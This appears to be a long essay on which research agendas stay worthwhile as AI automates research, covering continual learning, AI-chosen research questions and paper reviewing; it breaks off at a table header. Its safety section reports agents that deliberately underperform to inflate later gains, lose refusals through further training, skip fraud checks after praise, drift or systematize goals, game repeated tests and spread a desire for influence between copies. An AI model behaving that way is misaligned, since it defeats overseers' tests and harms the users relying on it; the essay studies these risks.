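The argument from benchmarks is weaker than it was in 2025, because some benchmarks now reward learning and are inexpensive to run. Many methods of evaluation and alignment still assume a single fixed model, as the keynote talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* observes. But a full run of *Continual Learning Bench* with its best system costs about $30, and a run of *Continual Learning Exam* with Opus 5 costs about $720 and takes 59 hours of agent time. An automated researcher could try dozens of memory systems on *Continual Learning Bench* in a week. People would still have to check for tricks, such as a system that deliberately scores badly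 when it starts afresh so that its gain looks larger.

Long tests are a better reason to expect slow progress, but they slow AI and people equally. People keep an advantage only if they are better at choosing what to measure. Simulation can save some of the time. *AhaBench* includes a vending-machine business that runs for a simulated year, and its results show why the whole record matters, not only the final balance. In a year without breakdowns or fraud, one model finished $495 ahead, but its balance over the year averaged a $10 loss because it did badly for months before recovering. A simulated business can speed up research on stock control, but it won't show how an agent adapts to a real manager who keeps changing her mind.

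Commercial incentive is the clearest of the other properties that make a field easy to automate. Patel points out that a customer can currently switch from one company's model to another's very easily. If a model had spent months learning how a business works, replacing it would be like dismissing an experienced employee, and the company that owns the model could charge more. Start-ups are already working on this. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* features one, Engram, that wants to write a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights.

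How much computing power continual-learning research needs depends on the method. Storing what a model learns as notes or written skills requires no training, so many automated researchers could try many designs. Changing the weights of a leading model takes far more computing power, and a method that works at a billion parameters may fail at a trillion. As with pre-training, a shortage of processors would slow the field without making an extra human researcher more useful.

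Continual learning therefore looks much like other research on making models more capable, except that its final test is unusually slow. There is little reason to expect people to keep designing memory systems or update rules for longer than they keep doing other work that can be scored. They seem more likely to keep deciding what good learning over months should look like, and whether a test that takes an afternoon predicts it.

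### Solved by people, solved by AI, or made unnecessary

The value of choosing this field depends on how the problem is solved as well as when. If people solve it, work on methods keeps its value until then, and the researchers who did that work will probably understand the new systems best. On Patel's forecast, a student could finish a five-year doctorate on forgetting with the problem still open, while on Kokotajlo's she would be halfway through when it was solved.

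If AI solves continual learning, her ideas for new update rules may lose their value well before then, because agents will be able to generate and test such ideas faster than she can. A good benchmark, or a set of records from agents in real jobs, would be worth more to her than another method, since the agents would need both the benchmark and the records.

Researchers may also not need to solve continual learning in its original form. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI called it "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle that distracts researchers when scaling up today's systems would give much the same result. Businesses might then be satisfied with models that have fixed weights, keep good notes and are replaced every few months. Agents would still need to learn on the job, but few people would care about catastrophic forgetting, much as few now care about designing visual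 features by hand.

Notes might be enough for some jobs, such as bookkeeping, where most lessons are facts and rules, while others, such as video editing, might need changes to the weights. A researcher could test this by running two copies of an agent in the same job for three months, one with notes only and the other with weight updates as well, and then giving both the same new work. If the notes-only copy did about as well in most jobs, research on updating weights would be a poor choice for a new doctorate. Patel expects some warning, because he thinks companies will release weak early versions of continual learning before any system learns as a person does.

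## Keeping systems safe when they go on learning

An agent that learns on the job needs to stay safe as it changes, whether it stores what it learns in notes or in its weights. Most current safety methods assume that a model stays the same after its developer trains, tests and releases it. If the model goes on learning, the test results soon apply to a version no longer in use, and its behaviour also keeps changing after its safety training.

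### Testing a model that keeps changing

Suppose a company tests an invoice agent in January, finds that it refuses to pay suppliers who aren't on an approved list, and releases it. If the agent never changes, the result still applies to every customer's copy in June. If it learns, one customer's copy may have spent those five months with a manager who praised it for paying quickly and another's with a strict auditor, and nobody has tested either copy since its release.

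Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that continued learning also undermines checks after release. Companies set up their filters and monitors using the version they released, so as the agent learns, a monitor may miss new kinds of misbehaviour or raise alarms about cases the agent can now handle.

In her talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, machine-learning researcher Stephanie Chan makes a related point: current tests are too expensive to run continually. Developers publish a model's test results in a model card, but those results hold only for the model on its release day. Chan imagines every Fortune 500 company having its own model, updated every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day.

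Some safety rules also depend on training having an end. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait at least 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models. If training never stopped, the company would need to count the 14 days from some other event. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel suggested that governments wanting safety checks should inspect companies every month or quarter instead of before each release. But a model that updates daily would go through about 90 versions between quarterly inspections.

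### When later learning undoes safety training

At present, safety training is one of the last things to change a model's weights. The forum post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the "last-mover advantage" of safety measures. Continual learning removes this advantage, because what the model learns on the job changes its weights after safety training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that safety training is stored in the same weights that later learning would change, so a model that can forget an old skill could also forget to refuse.

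Chan points out that fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, already has this effect. She cites research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets weakened models' safety training. In another of her examples, training OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b on a small collection of web text turned it back into something like a base model, which continues text but hasn't learned to act as an assistant.

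Some training examples harm a model's safety more than others. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues measured each example's gradient, which shows how strongly it pushes the model's weights to change. The examples with the largest gradients harmed safety most and pulled the model back towards its behaviour before safety training. Those with moderate gradients taught the new task with little harm, so developers may be able to keep a model safe by selecting the examples it trains on.

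A continual learner would need that protection repeatedly. *SafeAnchor* (2026) argues that the damage builds up as a model adapts to one field after another, while existing defences deal with a single round of adaptation. Suppose each update made a model lose 1% of its remaining refusals. A test before and after one update could easily miss that change, but after 100 updates the model would have only 37% of its refusals left.

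Keeping the weights fixed doesn't remove the problem. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes "memory misevolution", in which an agent saves interactions that earned good feedback and later uses them as a guide in similar cases. For example, an invoice agent might save several cases in which a manager thanked it for paying immediately, then start skipping a check that would have caught a fraud. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found several kinds of harmful change even in agents that used leading models of the time. Adding safety instructions to the prompt helped but didn't solve the problem.

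Continual learning could also weaken data filtering, in which developers leave dangerous material out of the original training text, because an agent might learn that material after release. A company could filter what the agent learns from, but someone trying to misuse the agent could supply harmful lessons one at a time, which would be harder to spot than a whole dataset. If the agent stores its lessons as text, the company can at least check them.

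### Three ways an agent's goals might change

The post on safety is part of *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series on how continual learning might affect agents' capabilities and safety. The post describes three ways an agent's goals might change after release. The evidence comes mostly from comparisons with people and early signs in current models, so these possibilities still need to be tested.

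An agent that keeps learning after release can pick up bad behaviour from training that the developer doesn't control. Before release, a company can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour, but at work the agent learns from whatever the job rewards. Similarly, people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their hours, and people in sales often get better at manipulating others. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to do a simulated student's homework without obvious signs that AI had written it. Bad behaviour learned on one task may also spread to others, as it did when training on insecure code made models behave badly more generally. One proposed remedy is to give the agent a small amount of training in good character each day before the updated version goes back to work.

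An agent might also change its goals by thinking about them. An agent told to be both helpful and harmless will meet cases where it can't fully be both, and it may respond by ranking one above the other. It might go further and replace several values with one simpler value that seems to explain them all, which AI researcher Richard Ngo calls value systematization. Utilitarians do something similar when they treat many ordinary moral rules as ways of increasing welfare. This kind of reasoning has led people to care more about animals, but an extreme version could justify killing to end suffering.

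Critics reply that an agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching. The post argues in response that planning already involves questioning smaller goals along the way, and that developers sometimes encourage deeper reflection. Anthropic, for example, says in its constitution for Claude, which sets out the values it wants the model to have, that it hopes Claude will examine and endorse those values. Until recently, any conclusion a chatbot reached disappeared at the end of the conversation. A continual learner could keep it, though this doesn't show that it would revise its most basic goals.

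Goals might also spread between copies of an agent. Several coding agents can already share a file of notes, so a bad lesson learned by one could quickly reach the others. Some chatbot personas have persuaded users to post prompts that recreate them in other conversations. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research argues that a desire for long-term influence is especially likely to spread, because an agent with that desire has a reason to pass it on.

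All three risks are greater if people can't read what an agent has learned or limit how far it moves from the tested version. Written notes are safer in this respect but easier to copy, so an agent could pass on its personality without copying a whole model. According to the post, companies are somewhat unlikely to publicly release agents with unlimited, unreadable updates. But open-source developers might, and if those agents were much more capable, companies would be under pressure to follow.

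### Tests for when the right answer changes

Researchers normally test a model by comparing its answers with a fixed answer key. That fails if the world changes and the model is supposed to change with it. Chan suggests metamorphic testing, which checks whether answers are consistent. The tester picks a change to the question, f, that shouldn't affect the answer. If the model answers y to question x, it should also answer y to f(x). Her example is a self-driving car that should obey traffic laws in the same way by day and by night. The laws may change between 2025 and 2030, but the car should still treat day and night alike.

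The same idea works for invoices. Suppose the agent may approve payments of up to $5,000 in January but only $2,000 in June. It should approve a $3,000 invoice in January and send it to a manager in June, so a test that expected the January answer would mark the correct June answer as a mistake. A consistency test could instead check whether the agent treats two $3,000 invoices the same way in June when only the supplier's name differs, which doesn't require the tester to know the current limit.

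However, an agent that wrongly approved every $3,000 invoice in June would pass this test too. Chan says researchers haven't yet applied such tests to continual learning, and that the tests probably won't be enough on their own. She also suggests classifiers that check a model's behaviour while people are using it. Some monitor the model's internal activity and need a fraction of the compute that a second language model would use to do the checking.

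Frequent testing creates another problem, because a model that learns from all its experience may learn from the tests. It could get better at the test questions without behaving better in real use. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose letting an agent work through many simulated sessions and pausing its learning at regular intervals to test it. The results could train a monitor to forecast how a deployed copy's behaviour will change. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, testing an ability before a lesson, straight after it and after a later update gives stronger evidence than a single score at the end of a long run. The repeated tests show when a change appeared and whether it lasted.

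Pacchiardi and colleagues see two possible obstacles to forecasting. Tiny differences between copies might grow until their behaviour becomes unpredictable, as happens with weather. Or a real agent might settle into a pattern of behaviour that none of the simulated agents reached. Many good runs can't rule out a danger, although one bad run can reveal it. If 300 simulated runs all ended well, the true rate of bad endings could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 1,000 of 100,000 copies in use would end badly, even if the simulation matched real work perfectly. The researchers recommend testing today's agents to find out how serious the two obstacles are. They also want developers to prefer designs that can pause or undo learning when behaviour becomes hard to predict.

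Better forecasts won't determine which changes are acceptable. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds no accepted criterion for goal drift. A military agent should change its priorities when it gets new intelligence, but not because it has misread its orders. From outside, the two changes may look alike. Chan compares the problem to the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of beliefs as a web, with firmly held beliefs at the centre and those that change with experience at the edge. She asks whether a model could have a protected centre, and how developers would know that it held the right values.

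### What nine researchers expected

The series also includes a survey of AI safety researchers, with nine usable responses. All the questions were optional, so some had only six or seven answers.

The respondents disagreed widely, with the lowest and highest answers 70 percentage points apart on each of the three forecasting questions. Five of seven thought it less than 50% likely that agents capable of continual learning would be in wide use within three years. Four of six thought it more than 50% likely that the first transformative AI, able to do most of the world's jobs, would learn continually. Eight of nine expected such agents to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected this to significantly change the goals of early transformative systems.

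They did agree that clarifying the concepts further would be valuable for safety, but they generally doubted that research on continual learning could advance safety more than capabilities. One respondent argued that if one design works better, the many people already looking for it will find it, so a safety researcher is unlikely to change which design gets adopted. A safer form of memory might also make agents more useful and so speed up their development.

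A survey this small shows very little about what safety researchers in general believe. Even if the seven people who answered the question about wide use had been a random sample, the share of all researchers who agree with the majority could be anywhere from 29% to 96%. They weren't a random sample. The people who ran the survey called it low-effort and changed many of their suggested projects afterwards, so the doubts about advancing safety may not apply to the final list. Wording also mattered, as one respondent gave a 40% chance of wide use within three years but would have given about 65% for working prototypes. The survey is mainly a reason not to plan a career around any single forecast.

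### Whether this work will stay valuable

Keeping systems safe as they go on learning will matter more if continual learning arrives soon, whether people or AI invent the method. A student who works on testing the resulting agents will then have more to study. If continual learning takes until 2032 or later, some of her work will still apply to agents that keep notes.

An early answer is also likely to help, because safety researchers may have little time between the invention of a continual-learning method and its wide use. Patel expects companies to release their best models sooner once those models learn mainly from use. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for about four months before releasing it to the public. Under continual learning, a company that waited that long would miss four months of lessons from customers.

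The main danger for a researcher is choosing work that depends on a design nobody adopts.

| Research | If agents learn by writing notes | If agents learn by changing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Checking saved notes for dangerous lessons | Useful | Little or nothing to read |
| Choosing training examples that do less harm to safety | Little use | Useful |
| Testing whether behaviour stays consistent | Useful | Useful |
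| Defining which changes are acceptable | Useful | Useful |

Learning through notes and learning through weights may both survive, since some jobs may need only notes. Steven Byrnes, who researches neuroscience and AI safety, argues that language models will have to change their weights to build whole new fields of knowledge, if they can do it at all. Assuming that weights will stay fixed is also a bet on one design. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* warns that learning through weights may be closer than people commonly assume, and that its arrival would have serious consequences for alignment research that relies on fixed weights.

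Chan suggests that if researchers solve continual learning in the right way, the methods that stop a model from losing old skills could also preserve its safety training. That would make separate work on protecting refusals less valuable. But a method that preserves everything equally well would also preserve outdated rules, so someone would still have to decide what the model should keep.

AI could also devise many of the tests. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that forecasting an agent's behaviour can be a standard machine-learning problem, because a computer can compare each forecast with what the agent later does. Automated researchers could improve the forecasts much as they tune training settings, and could write thousands of consistency tests and simulated managers. They would probably overtake a student who planned to spend five years writing such tests by hand.

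Even an accurate forecast doesn't settle whether the predicted behaviour is acceptable. An agent might learn from a manager that small invoices don't need a second approval. The manager may consider this sensible, while the auditor considers it a failure and the developer worries that the agent will skip other checks too. AI can describe the disagreement and suggest rules, but people still have to decide whose judgement counts, and they need some reason to trust the system advising them.

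Later AI also can't recreate missing records of how today's agents changed as they worked, so researchers have reason to start keeping such records now, with agents that already learn by saving notes. The records will be most useful if they include what each agent experienced, what it saved and how its behaviour changed, so that later researchers can ask questions nobody thought of at the time.

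## Choosing questions, judging results and studying people

Many researchers who expect AI to take over their coding and experiments still expect to choose the questions. People mostly divide work with AI this way now. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding tool, between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. But anyone who opens a coding tool already wants something from it, so this pattern doesn't show whether Claude could have chosen a good task.

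### Picking the next step

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic tried to measure part of that ability. It used Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that sent the session off course before it recovered. Anthropic showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them to propose a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, won 64%.

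Anthropic warns that the comparison is uneven because the company deliberately chose moments when the researcher could have done better. When it ran the same test on 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The Next Web left out this second test and reported that Claude had "matched the human's judgment" 51% of the time.

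How well a model would do in an ordinary session depends on how often researchers go wrong. Suppose it wins 64% of comparisons when the researcher is about to take a detour and 20% when she is about to make a strong move. If one moment in five is a detour, the model wins about 29% of all comparisons. It would win half only if about two-thirds of the moments were detours.

The judge's hindsight makes both sets of results harder to interpret. When the researcher had taken a detour, the judge had evidence that it went badly, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, which might have gone badly too. When the researcher had made a strong move, the judge had evidence that it worked. The judge may also have been biased toward ideas that a Claude model would produce. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, since the models faced the same moments. With 129 moments,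 each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the models probably improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Choosing a next step is also a smaller decision than choosing a question. A researcher who wants to know why a run crashed already knows what would count as an answer. Anthropic argues that the small decisions still matter a great deal, because paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes current AI scientists as better suited to incremental work than to revolutionary leaps. If both are right, people may keep making the leaps for some time, but most researchers spend their careers on the incremental work that AI is better suited to.

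Better tools have also made ideas more plentiful. Anthropic reports that its staff now produce far more ideas and initiatives than the company can pursue. In that situation, a reliable way to decide which ideas to drop is much more useful than another good idea.

### Letting agents choose the question

People had more control over earlier automated research than the finished papers suggested. They usually set the subfield or the goal, and sometimes picked the most promising papers to show. Fujimura (2026) removed some of that control in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*. A person set the area in one or two sentences, an off-the-shelf coding agent chose the question, and Fujimura reported all five runs in the evaluation.

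The instructions pointed the agent towards societal problems that it could study with open data. It had to list at least six technologies that had become possible since about 2024, look for fields where they would let someone make a judgement that hadn't been possible before, and write at least twelve questions. It then discarded or revised questions whose answers followed from definitions or that it couldn't check against public data. It scored the rest for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability, and chose the one with the highest total. A different model criticised its top five candidates, and another reran the finished study and reviewed the draft before the agent revised it.

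All five runs produced a complete paper without research advice from a person, after 6.5 to 11.7 hours of active work on the first draft. The agents wrote 77 candidate questions in nine fields, including health, energy and cultural heritage. But four of the five chosen studies used numerical summaries of satellite images, and the last two both used the same national inventory of wetlands, even though the runs had no access to each other's work. Fujimura attributes the overlap partly to the procedure, since few recent technologies have both public outputs and public data to check them against.

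Two AI models then reviewed the final papers, giving them average scores of 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10. They rated most of the papers at or near the standard for a workshop, but none clearly good enough for the main track of a leading conference. One reviewer gave an average novelty score of 3.0 out of 5, and the other gave 2.2. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the reviewer judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. The agent had selected its questions for novelty and unpredictability, so either it couldn't recognise those qualities or it had no better candidates to choose from.

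People also find it hard to judge a question in advance. Fujimura cites a study in which experts' research ideas seemed less novel than AI-written ones, and a follow-up in which the AI's advantage disappeared once the ideas were carried out. His own evidence has clear limits because only AI models judged the five papers, the same research model produced all five, and, as he discloses, he decided to count a pilot run after seeing three later results.

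The most useful result for anyone who hopes to keep choosing questions comes from 13 earlier runs, which Fujimura used to develop the instructions. When the area was computer science, the agents chose topics such as caches and coding tools. In one run, seven of the 15 candidates were about compression, storage, caching or removing duplicates, apparently because the agent was working under tight storage limits. Fujimura then replaced the field with a sentence about societal problems, and 14 of the next 15 candidates were about society. He changed other instructions at the same time, so the comparison isn't controlled. But it suggests that the person who sets the area can have great influence with very little work, so choosing areas could remain a human job without employing many people.

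### Doing it better and having the right to do it

Anthropic's comparison and Fujimura's runs suggest that AI doesn't yet choose research questions very well. If that is the only reason for people to choose them, it disappears when AI improves. Anthropic calls research taste a human advantage "for now" and suggests that models may acquire it as they acquired the ability to explain why a joke is funny. But that improvement wouldn't refute the view that people should choose the questions and understand the answers however good AI becomes.

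In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science. They argue that even then, one indispensable aim of science is for people to understand the world together, in service of their own ends. An oracle that gave correct answers nobody could explain would be useful, but people who relied on it couldn't tell when it had gone wrong or carry on without it.

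They derive a two-part test from this. The first part, human understanding, allows researchers to delegate a task only if the scientific community can still explain, defend and contest the resulting claims, and keeps the skills to do so. The second, human direction, requires accountable people to judge which questions matter and what the findings mean. The table applies the test to the student who suspects that removing duplicate passages from training text improves a model's arithmetic.

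| What she might hand to an agent | Human understanding | Human direction |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the filter and launching the runs | Passes once she can do this herself | Passes |
| Designing the comparison | Passes if she can explain why it needs a model trained on less, unfiltered text | Passes if she answers for the design |
| Searching thousands of filters for the best one | Fails until someone can explain why the winner works | Passes if a person chose the goal |
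| Deciding whether better arithmetic is worth worse recall of exact quotations | Passes if people understand the trade-off | Fails |

People may still use the filter if it fails the understanding part. Heidari and Mohseni would label the result verified but not yet understood, and treat explaining it as research in its own right. They compare such a result to general anaesthesia, which doctors used for more than a century without fully knowing how it worked.

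The test concerns the whole community, so one student who never learns to write a filter does little harm, but if every laboratory reasoned that way, the community would lose the skill. Heidari and Mohseni therefore want beginners to do the skill-building parts of research without AI until they are competent. They cite an experiment in which people who learned a programming library with AI help understood it less well afterwards, were worse at debugging, and did not save a significant amount of time.

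Nobody can see whether a researcher really chose a question or just accepted the one an AI ranked first, so Heidari and Mohseni set requirements that people can check. A named researcher must answer for the question, be able to give reasons for it, and have real authority to reject the AI's proposals. For their own paper, Heidari wrote the thesis and first draft without AI, but she discloses that the wording of the two-part test came from Claude's suggestions, which she adopted with minor changes. By their standard that is acceptable, because she and Mohseni can defend the wording.

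Heidari and Mohseni consider the objection that an AI might know human values perfectly and so choose better questions than people do. They reply that predicting an election with certainty wouldn't replace holding one, because the result gets its authority from people voting. This reply is persuasive for deciding whether to spend public money on cancer or on climate, but much less so for deciding which of two training settings to test. They accept this and would delegate many routine choices. Their principle therefore protects a few important decisions, and most of a researcher's working week could fall outside it.

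It also doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay for the work. Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that AI companies aren't bound by the norms of academic science. A company that benefits from an unexplained filter has little reason to wait for an explanation. A researcher who wants a career explaining such results needs a funder or university that values understanding for its own sake, or a company that needs to know when the filter will stop working.

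### Narayanan's condition

Arvind Narayanan gives a more practical reason to expect people to keep a role. His July 2026 keynote in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?*, applies the AI as Normal Technology framework, which he developed with Sayash Kapoor. The framework separates better models, the products built on them, early use of those products, and the reorganisation of work around them. He expects the reorganisation to take decades. When factory owners simply replaced their steam engines with electric generators, the results were disappointing. The large gains came after they rearranged their factories around the assembly line, which took 40 years. In Downes's (2026) summary of the argument, the bottlenecks are in decisions, testing and evaluation outside the AI lab, not in thinking.

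Narayanan advises researchers to build skills that complement AI, along with taste and judgement. If AI turns out to amplify people, someone who rushes to make money before their current skills become worthless may waste the best years for building these skills. But someone who spends those years on research skills will wish they had saved more money if AI replaces researchers. Whether the advice is sound therefore depends on how likely that is.

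He said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI systems that build better successors. He took that possibility seriously but argued that no milestone in a company's lab would suddenly put everyone out of work.

By November, people disagreed more sharply about whether the condition would last. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, said that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, had calculated that the self-improvement loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though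 he warned that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, discussed METR's estimate alongside Anthropic's plan to go public that month at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. The company therefore had a financial reason to welcome evidence of acceleration.

Doubling the pace isn't yet the kind of break Narayanan described. But his argument is less reassuring for machine-learning researchers than for lawyers or doctors, because an AI company uses the tools it makes and can test a cheaper training method without waiting for courts or hospitals to reorganise. The slow spread of AI through the economy won't help a student working to reduce the computing power that models need, though it may help one who studies how agents learn on the job, since workplaces will keep changing for years and each change will raise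 new questions.

Narayanan ended by envisioning people and AI achieving "co-superintelligence" together. Weston and Foerster had already proposed this goal while working at Meta, in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025). They wanted developers to train AI specifically to do research with people, from forming ideas to running experiments, because they considered this safer and easier to achieve than self-improving AI. A company could choose that goal, but competition pushes companies to automate research instead.

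### Studying people and rerunning studies

Research about AI tools goes out of date when the tools do. In his keynote abstract for the software-engineering conference MSR 2026, Emerson Murphy-Hill asked how anyone can produce lasting research when the tools change every few months. According to *Empirical software research in the age of AI*, part of his answer was to study people rather than tools.

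People's habits may well outlast any one model. Heidari and Mohseni, for instance, cite research on mammograms as evidence that people anchor on an AI's interpretation when they see it first. To test whether the same happens with experimental results, a machine-learning researcher could give participants experiments with known flaws, show half the participants an agent's explanation first, and count how many flaws each group finds.

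She could also make the study easy to repeat, as Murphy-Hill recommends. The experiments, the flaws and the scoring would stay the same, and only the explanations would come from a newer model. An agent could prepare the new version in a day. If participants missed as many flaws with each new model, the finding would probably be about people. If they missed fewer, the newer explanations might be better, or researchers might have learned to be more suspicious. In every round, she would need a group that saw no explanations, to distinguish either cause from a general improvement in skill.

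Murphy-Hill also recommended reporting results for different types of tool separately. Suppose code completion makes programmers 10% faster and agents make them 50% faster. If half of programmers use each, a study that reports only the average will report a gain of 30%. If 90% use agents a year later, that figure will be out of date. Readers could calculate the new average, 46%, if the study had reported the two gains separately and the tools hadn't changed much.

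He thought academics had some advantages in this work, although companies have more data, more computing power and access to professional developers. Academic grants often last for years, while six months is a long time in industry. He noted that the researcher Amy Ko read 900 papers before settling on a question. Academics can also spend time on interviews that explain why people behave as they do, and they have no product to defend.

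AI could still do much of the labour, including transcribing interviews and sorting the answers. Heidari and Mohseni make an exception for ethnography, in which a researcher spends time with the people she studies, because the method consists of building a relationship with them. Studies of people are also slow, because someone has to recruit participants and wait for them to act. This delay slows both AI and human researchers, as it does in long tests of continual learning.

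### Why cheap papers make checking scarce

In a March 2026 essay, Raffel said he expected mediocre papers to overwhelm conferences within about a year. Prospective students had already begun sending him drafts, and he suspected that a language model had produced the idea, code, experiments and text. A mediocre paper used to take researchers months to write, which limited how many there were to review.

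An increase in weak submissions makes published research less reliable even if reviewers are as careful as before. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 sound papers and 1,000 unsound ones, and its reviewers accept 80% of the sound papers and 20% of the unsound ones. It publishes 800 sound papers and 200 unsound ones, so 20% of its published papers are unsound. If the number of unsound submissions rises to 4,000, the same reviewers accept 800 of them, and half of the published papers are unsound. To get back to 20%, reviewers would have to accept only 5% of unsound papers. They would also have two and a half times as many papers to read, so each paper would get 40% of the time it got before.

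Reviewers can also no longer take polished prose as a sign of care. Heidari and Mohseni cite research showing that language models have weakened the link between how sophisticated a paper's writing is and how good the paper is.

Raffel hopes that faster experiments will lead researchers to raise their standards. Someone who has spent a year on a project understandably wants to publish the result even if it is unremarkable, but if the project took a week, she could abandon it and try something more ambitious. He doesn't expect standards to rise soon, and job candidates still benefit from long publication lists. Heidari and Mohseni propose judging researchers on a few works of their own choosing and limiting how many papers each author may submit. Both reforms would save reviewers' time, but universities and conferences would have to adopt them.

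### Whether AI can do the checking

Raffel also proposes having AI do the checks that reviewers should do but rarely have time for. An ideal reviewer would rebuild the method from its description, rerun the experiments, check each step of a proof and search for earlier work that the authors missed. Most reviewers read the paper once and take its claims at face value. Raffel thinks language models could already do many of these checks well.

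Fujimura's runs support him. The AI reviewer took between 20 and 73 minutes per paper and reproduced the reported numbers in every draft. Skill at rerunning other people's code will therefore probably lose value about as quickly as skill at writing it. However, the reviewer reran the agent's own code instead of writing an independent version, so it could have reproduced a mistake in that code. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer now reads every proposed change to the company's code. In a test on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the Claude website.

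AI can also find errors of interpretation. In Fujimura's last run, the agent tested whether satellite data helped to match wetlands with similar water conditions. Randomly shuffled data, used as a control, changed the results about as much as the real data did, but the draft's abstract still reported a benefit. The reviewer noticed, and the agent rewrote its conclusion to say that it hadn't established a benefit. Across the five papers, the agent fully or partly accepted all 40 of the reviewer's criticisms. Nobody knows how many errors remained, because no person had checked the papers. The reviews also came hours after the agent had chosen its question, too late to fix a study whose answer was predictable from the start.

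AI reviewers don't always agree with each other. On one of the five papers, one model gave a score of 6 out of 10 in both of its reviews, while the other gave 4 and recommended rejection in one of its reviews. Combining AI with human reviewers may not save much time. Murphy-Hill reported that reviews written with AI assistance tend to take longer and to be more positive, and both are problems for a conference with too many weak papers.

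A harder obstacle is that checking a result requires knowing what the right one would look like. *Happiness U-Curve*, the abstract of a 2026 keynote at the programming-languages conference PLDI, argues that the main bottleneck in software has moved from writing code to validating it, and that AI-generated programs often lack a specification to test them against. It recommends property-based testing, in which someone states a rule that the program should always obey and a computer searches for cases that break it. One such rule for the student's duplicate filter is that running it twice should give the same text as running it once. An agent can test this on a million documents overnight, and could probably have suggested the rule too. It would have more trouble with a rule about which passages count as duplicates, because two news reports of the same event might be redundant for one purpose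 and useful for another.

Heidari and Mohseni would let AI do the mechanical checks openly, but would require a human reviewer, whose name the editor knows, to understand the central argument and take responsibility for the recommendation. This takes a person hours even when AI has done all the checks, and *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* warns that scientists may no longer be able to engage deeply with enough of the work in their own fields. Heidari and Mohseni would therefore have people first explain the results whose failure would do the most harm or on which many other results depend. In machine learning, a benchmark that a hundred papers use would deserve that attention before any of those papers.

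## Assessing a research agenda from start to finish

Before committing to an agenda, a researcher has to judge how much of the work AI does now, how soon it will do the rest, and who needs the answer in the meantime. Making these judgements in a fixed order and writing each one down helps the researcher see which one to revisit when something changes.

### The procedure

1. Split the agenda into tasks that one person could finish in a few days or weeks.
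2. Try a current agent on each task and give the task an automation level.
3. Estimate when AI will be able to lead the remaining tasks, with an early date and a late one.
4. Name the people who would use the result and the date by which they need it.
5. Ask whether later automated research needs the result, either to get started or so that people can check it.
6. Find out who else is likely to produce the result, and when.
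7. Do the work, defer it, redesign it or drop it.

A researcher should drop an agenda if its users would get the answer about as soon without her. She should pursue it now if they need the answer before AI could supply it, or if people need the answer to start or trust automated research. She should defer the agenda if people will want the answer only after AI can produce it and nothing depends on the answer before then. Redesigning the agenda makes sense when only some of its tasks are worth doing now.

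She has to try the agent on her own tasks because measured performance varies enormously with the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI can handle software tasks about 20 times as long as METR's standard tasks when the work is easy and inexpensive to check, but only a half or a third as long when tasks are randomly selected from work inside AI companies. A model that manages one-hour tasks in METR's tests might therefore manage 20 hours of easily checked programming but only 20 to 30 minutes of a company's ordinary work.

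Those figures are for tasks that AI completes half the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that the internal tasks AI completes 80% of the time are about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. A student who relied on the headline measurements could easily rate her tasks a level too high.

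### Three verdicts

Suppose the person asking is a doctoral student who starts in January 2027 with three years of funding, a few processors and access to publicly available models. The table gives a judgement for each step. The dates are rough guesses.

| Judgement | Reaching the same performance with less computing power | Defining a correct explanation of a model's behaviour | Testing agents that learn on the job |
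|---|---|---|---|
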